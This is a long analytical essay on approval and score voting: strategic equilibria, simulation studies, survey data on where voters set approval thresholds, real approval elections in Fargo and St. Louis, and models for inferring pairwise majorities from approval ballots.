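The theorem about score voting does not cover rankings. Núñez and Laslier prove that two positional methods, such as the Borda count and vote-for-one, are equivalent only if they award the same points after rescaling. A Borda ballot forces a voter to put someone in the middle, so she can't reduce it to yes and no. If she could give each candidate any number of points up to the Borda maximum, the method would become score voting and the theorem would apply. The case against finer ballots is therefore limited to longer scales, and leaves open whether a compulsory ranking would do better or worse.

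The theorem also compares sets of equilibria. An election can have several equilibria, and the proof does not show that voters with score ballots would settle on the same one as voters with approval ballots.

### A committee where a middle score is best

When there are few voters, points are no longer proportional to influence. Suppose five people score three candidates from 0 to 2, and one of them values A at 1, B at 0.8 and C at 0. She gives A two points and C none. She thinks it equally likely that the other four voters have given A, B and C totals of 5, 5 and 0, or totals of 0, 6 and 6. A coin flip settles ties.

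| Her score for B | If the others gave 5, 5, 0 | If the others gave 0, 6, 6 | Her average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins | B and C tie | 0.70 |
| 1 | A wins | B wins | 0.90 |
| 2 | A and B tie | B wins | 0.85 |

One point is enough to keep C from tying B, but not enough to let B tie A. An approval ballot would have forced the voter to accept one of those ties. But in an election with a million voters, nobody can predict the totals closely enough to use a middle score this way.

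In Núñez and Laslier's example for small electorates, one voter randomises in equilibrium and another's only best reply is a middle ballot. But *Overstating*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that extra grades hardly change the set of possible winners even with few voters.

### Measuring everyone against the leader

If strategic score voting reduces to approval voting, the next question is what strategic approval totals measure. *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) gives a precise answer for elections in which voters know who is ahead. The paper assumes that each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so an upset is always possible, and that no voter is indifferent between any two candidates.

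For a trailing candidate to tie for first, she has to catch the leader. She could also tie with another trailing candidate, but only if the leader collapsed as well, and in a large electorate that is vanishingly unlikely by comparison. In the weighted average, nearly all the weight falls on the leader, so the leader's utility becomes the voter's threshold. The best ballot follows a simple rule:

- Approve everyone you like better than the expected leader, and nobody you like less.
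- Approve the leader only if you like the leader better than the expected runner-up.

This ballot is always sincere, and the voter doesn't need to know how much she likes anyone.

When everyone follows the rule and the results confirm their expectations, the winner must be the Condorcet winner. Every voter approves exactly one of the leader and the runner-up, so their shares add up to 100 percent, and the runner-up has less than half, with every other candidate further behind. Each trailing candidate's total is the number of voters who prefer that candidate to the leader, so a majority prefers the leader to each of them. Laslier also proves that if a Condorcet winner exists and has a single strongest rival, there is exactly one such equilibrium. If there is no Condorcet winner, more than half the voters prefer some other candidate to any announced winner, and expectations never settle without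 a tie.

In the running example, suppose an early poll is badly wrong and puts C first, A second and B third. The table shows what happens if the voters follow Laslier's rule and treat each result as the next poll.

| Expected order | The sixty approve | The forty approve | Approvals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | A and B | B and C | 60, 100, 40 |
| B, A, C | A | B | 60, 40, 0 |
| A, B, C | A | B and C | 60, 40, 40 |

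The third result confirms that A is ahead, and from then on nobody changes. (B and C now tie for second place, a case that Laslier's uniqueness result excludes, but the ballots come out the same whichever of them voters regard as the runner-up.)

A's lead of 20 equals the pairwise majority of 60 over 40, and it would be the same if the sixty valued B at 0.99 or at 0.01. With 0-to-10 score ballots, strategic voters would produce totals of 600, 400 and 400, which contain no more information. The result is a success by the majority standard, but by the welfare standard it loses 28 units of utility, the gap between B's 88 and A's 60. Voters who ignored the polls and followed Weber's rule would have avoided that loss. Even as head counts, the totals are reliable only for comparisons with the leader, since B ties with C.

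### When intensity affects a ballot but not the winner

Laslier's voters can ignore intensity because one close race matters so much more than the others that the rest are negligible. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, study three-candidate elections where this need not be so. They use Poisson games, in which voters don't know the exact turnout, which follows a Poisson distribution. Each voter who approves two candidates raises both totals, so the two totals are correlated.

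In many of their equilibria, a close race between A and B is the most likely. Close races between A and C and between B and C are less likely, and the chances of these two shrink at the same rate as each other as the electorate grows. A voter who ranks A first, C second and B third then has to weigh the risk that approving C will defeat A against the chance that it will stop B, and she approves C only if she likes C enough.

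Durand and colleagues prove that if all six possible rankings occur and a Condorcet winner exists, that candidate wins in at least one equilibrium. The running example has only two of the six rankings, so the result doesn't cover it. Other equilibria can elect someone else, so the researchers also simulated 10,000 elections. Each began with randomly drawn shares for the six rankings and a random poll unrelated to those shares. Utilities for second choices were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and after each new poll some voters switched to their best ballot.

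When a Condorcet winner existed, approval voting elected that candidate 99.96 percent of the time, compared with 66.1 percent for vote-for-one. Across all simulations, 47.2 percent of voters had a reason to approve only their favourite and 18.5 percent had a reason to approve their top two, regardless of how much they liked their second choice. For the remaining 34.3 percent, whether to approve the second choice depended on how much they liked that candidate.

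The intensity reflected in that last figure affects only the totals of candidates outside the main race. When the main race is between A and B, everyone who prefers A to B approves A and not B, and everyone with the opposite preference does the reverse. Strength of feeling affects only whether they also approve C. A's lead over B is therefore still a head count, which is why the Condorcet winner almost always wins.

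Durand and colleagues prove that approval voting guarantees a minimum level of welfare under two conditions. If a Condorcet winner exists and utilities for second choices follow the same symmetric distribution around 0.5 whatever the ranking, the winner's average utility is above 0.5 in every equilibrium with one leading race. Under the same conditions, vote-for-one can elect a candidate whose average utility is barely above 0.25.

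### When voters aren't sure who is ahead

Lehtinen's simulations come closer to a real exception, because strategic approvals in them push the candidate with the most utility into first place. Each election has 2,001 voters and three candidates, x, y and z, and all six rankings are equally likely. Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each combination of settings. In the most lopsided setting, a candidate's average utility to the voters who rank that candidate second is 0.75 for x, 0.5 for z and only 0.25 for y.

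Each voter receives a noisy signal of every candidate's support, estimates how likely each close race is, and approves a candidate if the expected gain is positive. In a version of the lopsided setting where the signals covered only first choices, about 87 percent of the voters who ranked x second approved x, compared with 50 percent for z and 12 percent for y. Since each candidate is the first choice of about a third of the voters and the second choice of another third, these rates give x about 62 percent approval, z 50 and y 37. The average utilities are 0.58, 0.50 and 0.42, so the approval totals exaggerate the differences but rank the candidates correctly.

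Lehtinen reports that approval voting often elected the utilitarian winner in close to 100 percent of elections, but did so less often when voters had more information. When the signals voters received also reflected how many people would honestly approve each candidate, supporters of a candidate, y, learned that y had no chance of winning. Almost all of them then approved their second choice, whether or not they liked that candidate.

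The disagreement with Laslier stems from different assumptions about what voters know. Lehtinen's electorates are close to a three-way tie, with first-choice shares that typically differ from a third by about one percentage point. The noise in voters' signals can be just as large, so they can't tell which race matters and have to consult their utilities. Laslier's voters know the order of finish, and Durand and colleagues' voters learn it from repeated polls.

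Uncertainty can make the averaging argument work again, because voters' thresholds can vary with their beliefs instead of their temperaments. Suppose the sixty voters disagree about which race will be close, so that their best thresholds for B are spread evenly between 0 and 1. B then beats A on average, just as with random thresholds. A longer scale still adds nothing, because each of these voters would give B either 0 or 10.

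Lehtinen later found a serious weakness in simulations with 2,000 voters and 1,000 elections per setting. If only one candidate's supporters vote strategically, they stop approving their second choices while everyone else still approves any candidate above the midpoint of their own scale. When only z's supporters were strategic in the lopsided setting, z almost always won, although x had the most utility. Z's supporters gained from this, so they had no reason to stop. When a random half of all voters were strategic, the results stayed reasonably good.

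Score ballots do not prevent this. One of the sixty who honestly gives A 10 and B 8 adds two points to A's lead over B, while one who exaggerates by giving B 0 adds ten, as much as five honest voters.

### Do real voters exaggerate?

The argument assumes that people vote to change the winner. Many probably do, though far from all. Durand and colleagues cite an estimate by Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe that 64 to 89 percent of the electorate in Japanese general elections was strategic. Laslier recalls the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where 97,421 people voted for Ralph Nader and George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes. Those elections used vote-for-one, in which a strategic voter may have to abandon her favourite. On a score ballot, she can give a disliked rival 0 instead of 3 and still support her favourite, so exaggeration might be more common. But exaggerating is very unlikely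 to change the result, and the economist Gabriel Carroll argues that most people will vote sincerely when they stand to gain so little.

*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that tested score voting with 2,340 participants during the 2012 French presidential election. According to Núñez and Laslier, voters in this and an earlier French study often said they appreciated being able to express their opinions more finely than a single vote allows. Someone who intended to use only the top and bottom grades would have little reason to value the ones in between. But the grades couldn't affect who became president, so participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating and might grade differently in a binding election.

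The choice of scale also matters. The title of Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon's 2021 article on score voting refers to "regrettable grading scale effects". Such effects couldn't arise if everyone used only the highest and lowest grades, because all scales would then be interchangeable. An effect on grades changes the winner only if it is larger than the gap between the leading candidates, so it matters most in close contests.

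The number of honest voters needed for a longer scale to elect the utilitarian winner depends on the electorate. In the running example, suppose some of the sixty vote honestly and the rest give A full support and B none, while the forty give B full support and A none. On score ballots, each honest voter gives B 8 points, so B needs 26 of them to beat A. On approval ballots, honest voters who follow Weber's rule approve B, so B needs only 21. With 21 to 24 honest voters, B, the utilitarian winner, wins only on approval ballots.

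Now suppose B is worth 0.4 to the sixty, which still leaves B narrowly ahead on total utility. Weber's rule puts their approval threshold at about 0.47, so none of them approves B, and A wins 60 to 40 even if they all vote honestly. The longer scale of score ballots helps here because it allows B to win, but only if at least 51 of the sixty give B an honest 4 instead of exaggerating.

### Random checks that reward honesty

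Election designers could also give voters a reason to rank candidates honestly. In *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, Núñez and Pivato propose deterring false rankings with a small chance of an audit, as tax authorities do with tax returns. In their Borda count example, officials count the rankings as usual with probability 1 − q. With probability q, they instead draw one voter and two candidates at random and elect whichever of the two that voter ranked higher. If officials draw a voter's ballot, a false ranking can only hurt her. Otherwise, it can help her only if the ordinary count is nearly tied. If a near-tie is unlikely enough, she does best by ranking the candidates honestly.

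Núñez and Pivato say that the idea extends to approval and score voting, with a different check for each. A check for scores has to reward exact numbers, and one that would work is easy to construct. Officials draw a voter, a candidate and a random number between 0 and 1. If the voter's score for the candidate, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is at least as high as the number, that candidate wins. Otherwise, officials hold a lottery in which her top-rated candidate wins with a probability equal to the number, and her bottom-rated candidate wins if the top-rated one doesn't. A voter who values B at 0.8 on this scale prefers B to the lottery when the number is below 0.8 and prefers the lottery when it is above, so reporting 0.8 is best for her.

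The scheme works only if voters think near-ties are rare enough. Officials draw a given voter with probability q/N, where N is the number of voters, so the chance of a near-tie has to be small even compared with q/N. Núñez and Pivato therefore assume that N times the chance of a near-tie shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. They can then let q shrink to zero more slowly than that product, so that a large election almost always ends in the ordinary way.

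That assumption is reasonable when voters expect a clear margin and regard one another's votes as independent. It fails when they have little idea who will win. In a two-way race with a million voters, one voter might think the lead could fall anywhere up to 100,000 votes either way. For her, the chance that a single vote matters is about one in 100,000. If q is one in a thousand, the chance that officials check her ballot is one in a billion. Even if they held a check in every election, it would be one in a million, still too small to outweigh the temptation to exaggerate. Voters might also resent the scheme, because whenever officials carry out a check, one person's ballot can elect a candidate whom nearly everyone else rejects.

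## Where voters draw the line between yes and no

The averaging argument holds only if voters' thresholds are spread across the scale and are unrelated to which candidate they support. Critics of approval voting expect thresholds to cluster, move together or differ between camps. Testing either claim requires data from people who have both rated the candidates and filled in an approval ballot. Barbaro and Kurella analyse three groups of such people.

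### Three elections with ratings and approvals

In Grenoble, 1,069 participants in an experiment alongside the 2017 French presidential election approved or rejected each of eleven candidates. They also marked each candidate on a line from "against" to "for", with "indifferent" in the middle. In the Austrian city of Graz, 937 voters surveyed outside polling stations during a 2019 state election rated six parties from −20 to 20. In an online experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, 1,365 respondents used a slider to rate twelve candidates from 0 to 100. Ratings from all three are converted here to a 0-to-1 scale.

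None of these ballots counted, so nobody had a reason to vote strategically. The data can therefore show where people draw the line when moving it gains them nothing, which may differ from where they draw it in a close race. The Graz and 2022 samples also lean young and left.

Most of the ballots were sincere. In Grenoble, 90 percent of respondents never rated a rejected candidate above an approved one, compared with 86 percent in Graz and 81 percent in 2022. If a tie between an approved and a rejected candidate also counts as a failure, the figures fall to 89, 67 and 64 percent. (The paper's table swaps the labels of these two tests, since anyone who passes the harder one must also pass the easier one.) In the 2022 data, a rating of 50 can mean either indifference or no answer. With all the 50s removed, 85 percent pass the easier test and 77 percent the harder one. These are good results,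 given that respondents judged up to twelve candidates and one stray mark was enough to fail.

### A line well above the middle

Barbaro and Kurella estimate each voter's threshold as the midpoint between the lowest rating she gave an approved candidate and the highest she gave a rejected one. The median threshold is about 0.65 in all three datasets, and most thresholds fall between 0.5 and 1. On the Grenoble line, 0.5 meant indifference, so the typical voter there approved only candidates she clearly favoured.

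About 90 percent of the French respondents also put the threshold above their own median rating, as did about two thirds of those in Graz. This is less informative than it seems, because anyone who sincerely approves fewer than half the candidates has a threshold at or above their median rating, and 70 percent of the Graz respondents approved only one or two of the six parties.

A comparison with Weber's rule, under which voters approve every candidate they rate above their own average, is more informative. In Grenoble, approved candidates had an average rating of 0.80 and rejected ones 0.19. A voter who approved three candidates and gave exactly those ratings would have an average of 0.36 across all eleven. Under Weber's rule she would also approve anyone she rated 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.65 she wouldn't. If she is typical, voters use a much higher threshold than the rule does.

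The midpoint method probably makes thresholds look more alike than they are. If a voter's lowest yes is at 0.9 and her highest no is at 0.4, her real threshold could be anywhere in between, but the method puts it at 0.65. The thresholds are also on the survey's fixed scale, whereas the averaging argument puts each voter's worst candidate at 0 and her best at 1. On that scale, a threshold of 0.65 becomes 0.81 for a voter whose ratings run from 0 to 0.8, and 0.56 for one whose ratings run from 0.2 to 1.

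Barbaro and Kurella think that high thresholds reflect the strength of people's preferences, and that voters use the threshold more to support candidates they like than to block those they can't stand. This is their reply to Saari and Van Newenhizen's claim that results are arbitrary because they depend on where voters set the threshold. Their data do count against arbitrary placement, because the median threshold hardly differs across two countries and three kinds of survey. But if everyone sets a high threshold, that can also distort the totals.

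### What a high threshold does to the totals

Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9, which gives the right median. In the running example, 80 percent of the sixty would approve B, whom they value at 0.8, and B would beat A by 88 to 60, the same result as with thresholds spread over the whole scale. The weaker compromise candidate in the earlier example of two camps of fifty would lose. Everyone values that candidate at 0.6, which gives the highest total utility, but only 40 people would approve, while each camp's leader would get 50 approvals. Under these thresholds, a difference in utility between 0.4 and 0.9 counts double and a difference below 0.4 doesn't count, so a candidate whom every voter rates at 0.4 gets no approvals, the same as one whom every voter detests.

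A poll by the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, shows a similar pattern. In November 2019 it asked 1,142 likely voters in the Democratic presidential primaries to approve any of 19 candidates and to rate from 0 to 5 how much they wanted each one elected. Elizabeth Warren came first on both measures, with 74 percent approval and an average rating of just over 4. The five candidates behind the four front-runners averaged between 2 and 3. If voters' thresholds for approval had been spread evenly across the scale, 40 to 60 percent of respondents would have approved these five, but only about 25 to 40 percent did. The other ten candidates averaged between 1 and 2, which would have given them 20 to 40 percent approval, but eight of them got less than 10 percent.

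The approval totals exaggerated the distance between popular and unpopular candidates, but the top seven candidates were the same, and in the same order, on both measures. The exaggeration matters little when one candidate leads on almost any scale, as Warren did.

In Grenoble, too, voters' high threshold for approval didn't produce an odd winner. Emmanuel Macron had the most support when people could name only one candidate. Jean-Luc Mélenchon came second, though he would have beaten Macron in a runoff. Benoît Hamon won the approval vote by a clear margin over Macron, and was also the Borda and Condorcet winner. Strict thresholds tend to hurt candidates who are many people's second choice, so this was a fair test of approval voting, though only a single test in one city.

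### Two groups, or more than two

A voter's exact threshold matters only if she rates some candidates near it. If she rates three candidates around 0.9 and the rest around 0.1, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 produces the same ballot. Barbaro and Kurella found almost nobody with strictly dichotomous preferences, so they tested two looser versions.

A voter has *weakly dichotomous* preferences if her ratings of candidates differ less within the approved and rejected groups than between them. Barbaro and Kurella measure these differences mainly with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. By this test, 68 percent of respondents in Grenoble qualify, compared with 51 percent in Graz and 55 percent in 2022. With three other inequality measures, the share ranges from 39 to 74 percent.

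The result depends heavily on how one divides the Gini coefficient into within-group and between-group parts. An older method raises the three shares to 85, 76 and 78 percent, while a recent proposal, which calculates the two parts by different methods, cuts them to about 49, 6 and 35 percent. The share for the Graz voters therefore ranges from about 6 to 76 percent. Barbaro and Kurella give reasons for their choice of method, but a result that varies this much can't support a precise claim about how many voters think in two groups.

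For a sincere ballot, the older method amounts to testing whether the ballot puts in order more than half of the voter's preferences, with each pair of candidates weighted by the gap between their ratings. About four in five ballots do, which is encouraging, but the test is easy to pass for anyone who approves several candidates. If a voter's ratings of eleven candidates are evenly spaced, they don't divide the candidates into groups, yet she passes with 60 percent if she approves three candidates and fails with 45 percent if she approves two. This may partly explain why about three quarters of the respondents who approved at least three candidates qualified as weakly dichotomous, a higher share than in the samples as a whole.

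The other version avoids this problem by ignoring the approvals. An algorithm finds the number of clusters that best fits each person's ratings. Two clusters fit best for 62 percent of respondents in Grenoble, 78 percent in Graz and 46 percent in 2022. Barbaro and Kurella call preferences *quasi-dichotomous* only if the two clusters are also far apart, which lowers the shares to 47, 34 and 32 percent.

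Because this method needs only ratings, it could also be applied to 212,729 people in 172 national election studies from 54 countries. On average, two clusters fit best for 57 percent of respondents, three for a quarter, and four for 18 percent. Two clusters are thus the best simple description of most voters' ratings, but for about four in ten, an approval ballot has to split a cluster or merge several.

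The clusters also correctly predict about 78 percent of the yeses and noes on people's ballots, but two ballots that each approved three of eleven candidates at random would agree on 60 percent of the candidates. The predictions are most accurate for the far right, at about 97 percent for Marine Le Pen in Grenoble, Éric Zemmour in 2022 and Austria's Freedom Party. Accuracy is only 58 to 61 percent for some minor candidates and parties of the left and centre, such as the Communist Fabien Roussel and the Austrian liberal party NEOS. In samples that lean left, many of these must be second or third choices. It is hardest to predict where voters will draw the line among candidates they half like, and those candidates' totals depend on where it falls.

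### How many candidates people approve

Public elections provide approval ballots but no ratings, and fewer of those ballots are now available. Fargo used approval voting in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025) then prohibited it, along with ranked-choice voting, which nobody in the state was using, according to the Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system* (2025). Fargo voters went back to choosing one name in the mayoral election of June 2026, according to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo’s novel voting system* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Ben Koppelman, complained that approval voting elects candidates who "pander to the middle". St. Louis adopted approval voting in 2020 for primaries that send two candidates to a general election. It used the method again in March 2025, when Cara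 Spencer and Mayor Tishaura Jones advanced, as St. Louis Public Radio (2025) reported. Several scientific societies, including the American Mathematical Society, have also used approval ballots.

Felix Sargent's site approval.vote covers 38 approval races, in which voters approved 1.3 candidates on average. The St. Louis figures below come from its *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021), *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025) and *St. Louis, MO Alderman* (2025). The Fargo figures for 2020 come from the Center for Election Science, and those for the 2022 mayoral race and the 2024 commission race come from approval.vote's *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) and *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024). The figures for Fargo's 2022 commission race come from Hamlin (2022), in *Fargo’s Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly*, and Smith (2022), in *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota,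 St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV*, whose figures differ slightly.

| Election | Places | Candidates | Approvals per ballot | Approved only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 2 | 3 | 1.23 | 80% |
| St. Louis Ward 3, 2025 | 2 | 3 | 1.27 | 77% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 2 | 4 | 1.40 | 67% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 | 2 | 4 | 1.56 | unknown |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 1 | 7 | 1.59 | about 60% (poll) |
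| Fargo commission, 2020 | 2 | 7 | 1.8 | unknown |
| Fargo commission, 2024 | 2 | 7 | 2.21 | unknown |
| Fargo commission, 2022 | 2 | 15 | 2.9 to 3.1 | unknown |

When more candidates run, voters approve more of them but a smaller share. The share is about 41 percent in the comptroller's race, 23 percent for mayor of Fargo and 20 percent with fifteen candidates. In the poll with 19 presidential candidates, respondents approved 4.9 on average, or 26 percent, and fewer than 9 percent approved only one. The share would stay the same if voters held every candidate to the same standard and the extra candidates were as good as the rest. So either the extra candidates are less popular or less well known, or some voters decide in advance to approve only a few.

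The number of seats also matters. With seven candidates, Fargo's voters approved an average of 1.59 for mayor, but 1.8 and 2.21 in the two commission races, which each filled two seats. Switching to approval voting made little difference at first. In 2018, when the old rule allowed up to two votes, voters cast an average of 1.6, only 0.2 fewer than in 2020.

The average number of approvals per voter is a poor guide to how many voters approved only one candidate. In a 2007 election for Dartmouth College's board of trustees, alumni approved an average of 1.81 out of four candidates. If everyone who approved more than one candidate approved two, 19 percent of voters approved only one. If they all approved three, 60 percent approved only one. The second case is plausible because three official nominees faced one outsider.

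A voter may approve only one candidate because she likes only one, because she has a high threshold, or because she is protecting her favourite. FairVote favours the last explanation. It points to the Independent Party of Oregon's poll on the 2016 presidential race, in which voters approved 1.38 candidates on average and more than 70 percent approved only one. The same voters approved nearly four out of five proposals on government transparency. A yes to one proposal can't defeat another, so voters had no reason to withhold support from proposals they liked. But at least two thirds of them supported every proposal, and they may simply have liked the proposals more than the politicians.

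Smith quotes Steven Hill, an opponent of approval voting, who cites a study in which 24 percent of voters said they approved only one candidate for fear of hurting their favourite. Hill also quotes Fargo's mayor, Tim Mahoney, who guessed that every candidate was telling supporters to "just vote once". Smith replies that voters were already close to the best strategy, because theory predicts between 1.4 and 1.9 approvals per ballot for Fargo and the real figure was 1.59. This is weak evidence, because the range is wide and sincere voters with high thresholds could easily produce an average within it. Smith also points out that an average of 1.59 could mean that 41 percent of voters approved only one candidate or that 60 percent did.

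St. Louis provides a rough check on whether voters' approval thresholds move together from one election to the next. Approvals per ballot fell from 1.56 in 2021 to 1.40 in 2025. Most of the drop came from the one candidate who changed between the elections. Lewis Reed got 39 percent approval in 2021, and Michael Butler got 25 percent in 2025. The other three candidates ran both times, and their combined approvals hardly changed, from 118 per hundred ballots to 115. Two elections can't rule out that voters in general became pickier, but these two give little sign of it.

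### Whether rival camps set different thresholds

The bias argument depends on one camp approving the other's candidate more readily than the reverse. If the camps are equal in size, a difference of ten percentage points in how often they approve each other's candidate shifts the margin by five percent of the electorate. Barbaro and Kurella don't report thresholds by favourite candidate, but anyone with their data could group respondents by the candidate they rated highest and compare where each group drew the line.

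They come closest by testing whether voters' politics predict the shape of their ratings. In the 172 election studies, a voter's position from left to right had no significant effect on whether her ratings formed two distinct groups. The odds of two groups rose by about 5 percent with each step away from the centre on an eleven-point scale. This difference is small, and voters whose ratings form two groups could still set their approval thresholds high or low.

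Real ballots show large differences between candidates. In the Independent Party of Oregon's poll, 76 percent of the people who approved Donald Trump approved nobody else, against 53 percent for Hillary Clinton and 40 percent for Bernie Sanders. In St. Louis in 2025, the gaps between the two leading candidates were smaller:

| Race | Leader's approvers who approved nobody else | Runner-up's approvers who approved nobody else |
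|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 61% (Spencer) | 58% (Jones) |
| Comptroller | 67% (Baringer) | 76% (Green) |
| Ward 3 | 72% (Cohn) | 56% (Adams) |

Trump's supporters were probably stricter than Sanders's, but these figures don't prove it, because they cover everyone who approved a candidate, not only those who liked that candidate best. A popular second choice will have many approvers who also approved someone else, even if her own supporters are strict. Voters who approved only Sanders presumably liked him best, but his other approvers may have preferred someone else they approved. Among the approvers who did like him best, the share who approved nobody else could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. For Trump, the range is 76 to 100 percent.

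The St. Louis mayoral primary has the same gap. About 3,120 people approved both Spencer and Jones. If they all preferred Jones, they made up 27 percent of Jones's side, and nobody on Spencer's side approved Jones. If they all preferred Spencer, they made up 13 percent of Spencer's side, and nobody on Jones's side approved Spencer. Spencer had twice as many approvals as Jones, so their preferences made no difference to who came first, but in a close race they would determine whether the totals could be trusted.

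Researchers could fill this gap with an exit poll at a binding approval election, asking voters to rate the candidates and copy out their ballots. The poll would also show whether people raise their thresholds when the result counts. Repeating it with the same voters at the next election would show how much of the variation in thresholds comes from lasting temperament and how much from reactions to each year's candidates.

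## Whether approval totals reveal pairwise majorities

Most approval elections leave no record except the ballots, so applying the majority standard means inferring the head-to-head results from them. The totals would identify the Condorcet winner if every voter followed Laslier's leader rule and the polls were right, but a ballot doesn't show whether the voter used that rule.

### What the ballots settle by themselves

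Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002), in *On the model dependence of majority preference relations*, illustrate the problem with 65 invented ballots.

| Candidates approved | Voters |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| A | 20 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 5 |
| All three | 5 |

A wins with 30 approvals, against 24 for C and 21 for B. Twenty-four voters approve A but not B, and 15 approve B but not A. The other 26 approve both or neither, so their ballots don't show which they prefer. If everyone is sincere and nobody is indifferent, between 24 and 50 of the 65 voters prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, between 21 and 50 prefer A to C.

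The ballots therefore fit an electorate in which A beats both rivals 50 to 15. They also fit one in which A loses to B 41 to 24 and to C 44 to 21. In the second electorate, A is the approval winner but also the Condorcet loser, the candidate who loses every pairwise contest.

Without further assumptions, approval ballots show that a majority prefers A to B only if more than half the voters approve A and reject B. This seldom happens. Regenwetter and colleagues analyse twelve three-candidate elections from professional societies, and only one winner comes close to meeting this condition against both rivals. In that election, held by the Mathematical Association of America, 3,530 members approved at least one candidate. Of these, 1,827 approved B but not C, and 1,997 approved B but not A, so B has a proven majority over each. But another 510 members left their ballots blank. If they count as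 voters with unknown preferences, B falls short of half in both comparisons.

### Two models of the missing preferences

Going further requires an assumption about the 26 voters who treated A and B alike. The simplest is that they are indifferent between the two. In this two-group model (Regenwetter and colleagues call the general version the topset model), every voter has dichotomous preferences and approves the group she prefers. A then beats B by 24 to 15 and C by 21 to 15, while C beats B by 14 to 11, so A is the Condorcet winner.

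The two-group model assumes dichotomous preferences, under which the majority order always matches the approval order. That match is therefore no evidence that approval voting elects Condorcet winners. Ballots cannot refute the model, because every possible ballot corresponds to exactly one way of sorting the candidates into two groups. Defending the model requires evidence from outside the ballots, but Barbaro and Kurella found hardly any voters whose ratings fell into two groups of equals.

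The other model is the size-independent one, which Jean-Claude Falmagne and Michel Regenwetter proposed in 1996 and which also lies behind the link between approval totals and the Borda count. Each voter ranks all the candidates, separately picks a number k, and approves her top k. In the form that Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Choosing subsets*, use, the model requires that for every set X of candidates,

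*share of ballots approving exactly X = share of voters who approve |X| candidates × share of voters whose top |X| candidates are X,*

where |X| is the number of candidates in X.

The important assumption is in the word "separately", which means that people who approve one candidate have the same mix of rankings as people who approve two. With three candidates, ballots with one yes then show what share of all voters rank each candidate first, and ballots with two yeses show what share rank each candidate last.

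Forty of the 65 voters approve one candidate, and half of them choose A. Ten voters approve two candidates, and half of them leave out A. Under the model, 50 percent of the electorate therefore ranks A first and 50 percent ranks A last, so A ties with both B and C. The model also implies that 40 percent of voters rank the candidates A > C > B, 10 percent A > B > C, 25 percent B > C > A, and 25 percent C > B > A, so C beats B by 65 percent to 35.

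So a defender of approval voting could use the two-group model to argue that these ballots elected the Condorcet winner, and a critic could use the size-independent model to argue that there wasn't one. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that, throughout the literature on approval voting and Condorcet winners, claims about unobserved majorities also depend on assumptions about how voters fill in ballots.

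The tie in this example is fragile because there are only ten ballots. If one of the five voters who approved B and C had approved A and C instead, A would beat both rivals in every solution of the model except two borderline ones, where A would beat one and tie the other. If one of the four voters who approved A and C had approved B and C instead, the model would imply that 50 percent of voters rank A first and 60 percent rank A last, which is impossible.

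Ballot data can contradict the size-independent model, but not the two-group model. With three candidates, the size-independent model implies that A's share of the one-yes ballots can't be larger than the share of two-yes ballots that include A, because everyone who ranks A first also has A in her top two. The same must hold for B and C.

### Twelve elections

Regenwetter and Grofman applied the model to ten real and mock elections in *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* (1998). The model fit seven of them. In all seven, the approval winner was also the Borda winner, and there was strong evidence that approval voting had picked the Condorcet winner where one existed. Regenwetter and colleagues added two elections in 2002 and compared both models. Of the twelve elections, the five whose labels begin with A come from the economist Nicolaus Tideman's collection.

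| Election | Ballots | Ballots with exactly two yeses | Approval order | Majority orders that fit the size-independent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Management Science 1 | 1,567 | 722 | B, C, A | B, C, A or C, B, A |
| Institute of Management Science 2 | 1,377 | 418 | C, B, A | C, B, A or B, C, A |
| Mathematical Association of America 1 | 4,040 | 469 | C, A, B | C, A, B or A, C, B |
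| Mathematical Association of America 2 | 4,040 | 280 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| A16 | 128 | 5 | A, C, B | none |
| A25 | 183 | 5 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| A29 | 68 | 1 | A, C, B | none |
| A30 | 58 | 1 | A, B, C | none |
| A72 | 272 | 87 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers | 55,969 | 7,491 | A, B, C | A, B, C or A, C, B or a cycle |
| Society for Social Choice and Welfare | 71 | 4 | A, C, B | A first, B and C tied |
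| Society for Judgment and Decision Making | 67 | 11 | B, A, C | B, A, C or A, B, C or a cycle |

Three elections violate the model. For the other nine, the two models agree completely in three and partly in six, and two of those six allow a majority cycle. In all nine, the approval winner is the Condorcet winner in at least one solution, and in four elections this holds in every solution.

This is a fairly good record for approval voting, but the violations are weaker evidence than they look. Election A29 fails because 13 of its 23 ballots with one yes went to A, while its only ballot with two yeses left A out. Even if 57 percent of voters rank A first, a single voter's top two could exclude A with a probability of up to 43 percent. A30 also fails because of one ballot, and A16 because of five. In all three elections, more than half the voters approved everybody, which reveals nothing about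 their preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues take the observed shares literally, without allowing for chance, so neither these failures nor A25's success is strong evidence about the model.

In large elections, the difficulty is different. Even if the model is right, the ballots may not determine the majorities. Regenwetter and Grofman work through the first Mathematical Association election, where the ballots imply these shares:

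| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 37.9% | 18.9% | 43.2% |
| Ranked second | 32.0% | 25.7% | 42.3% |
| Ranked last | 30.1% | 55.4% | 14.5% |

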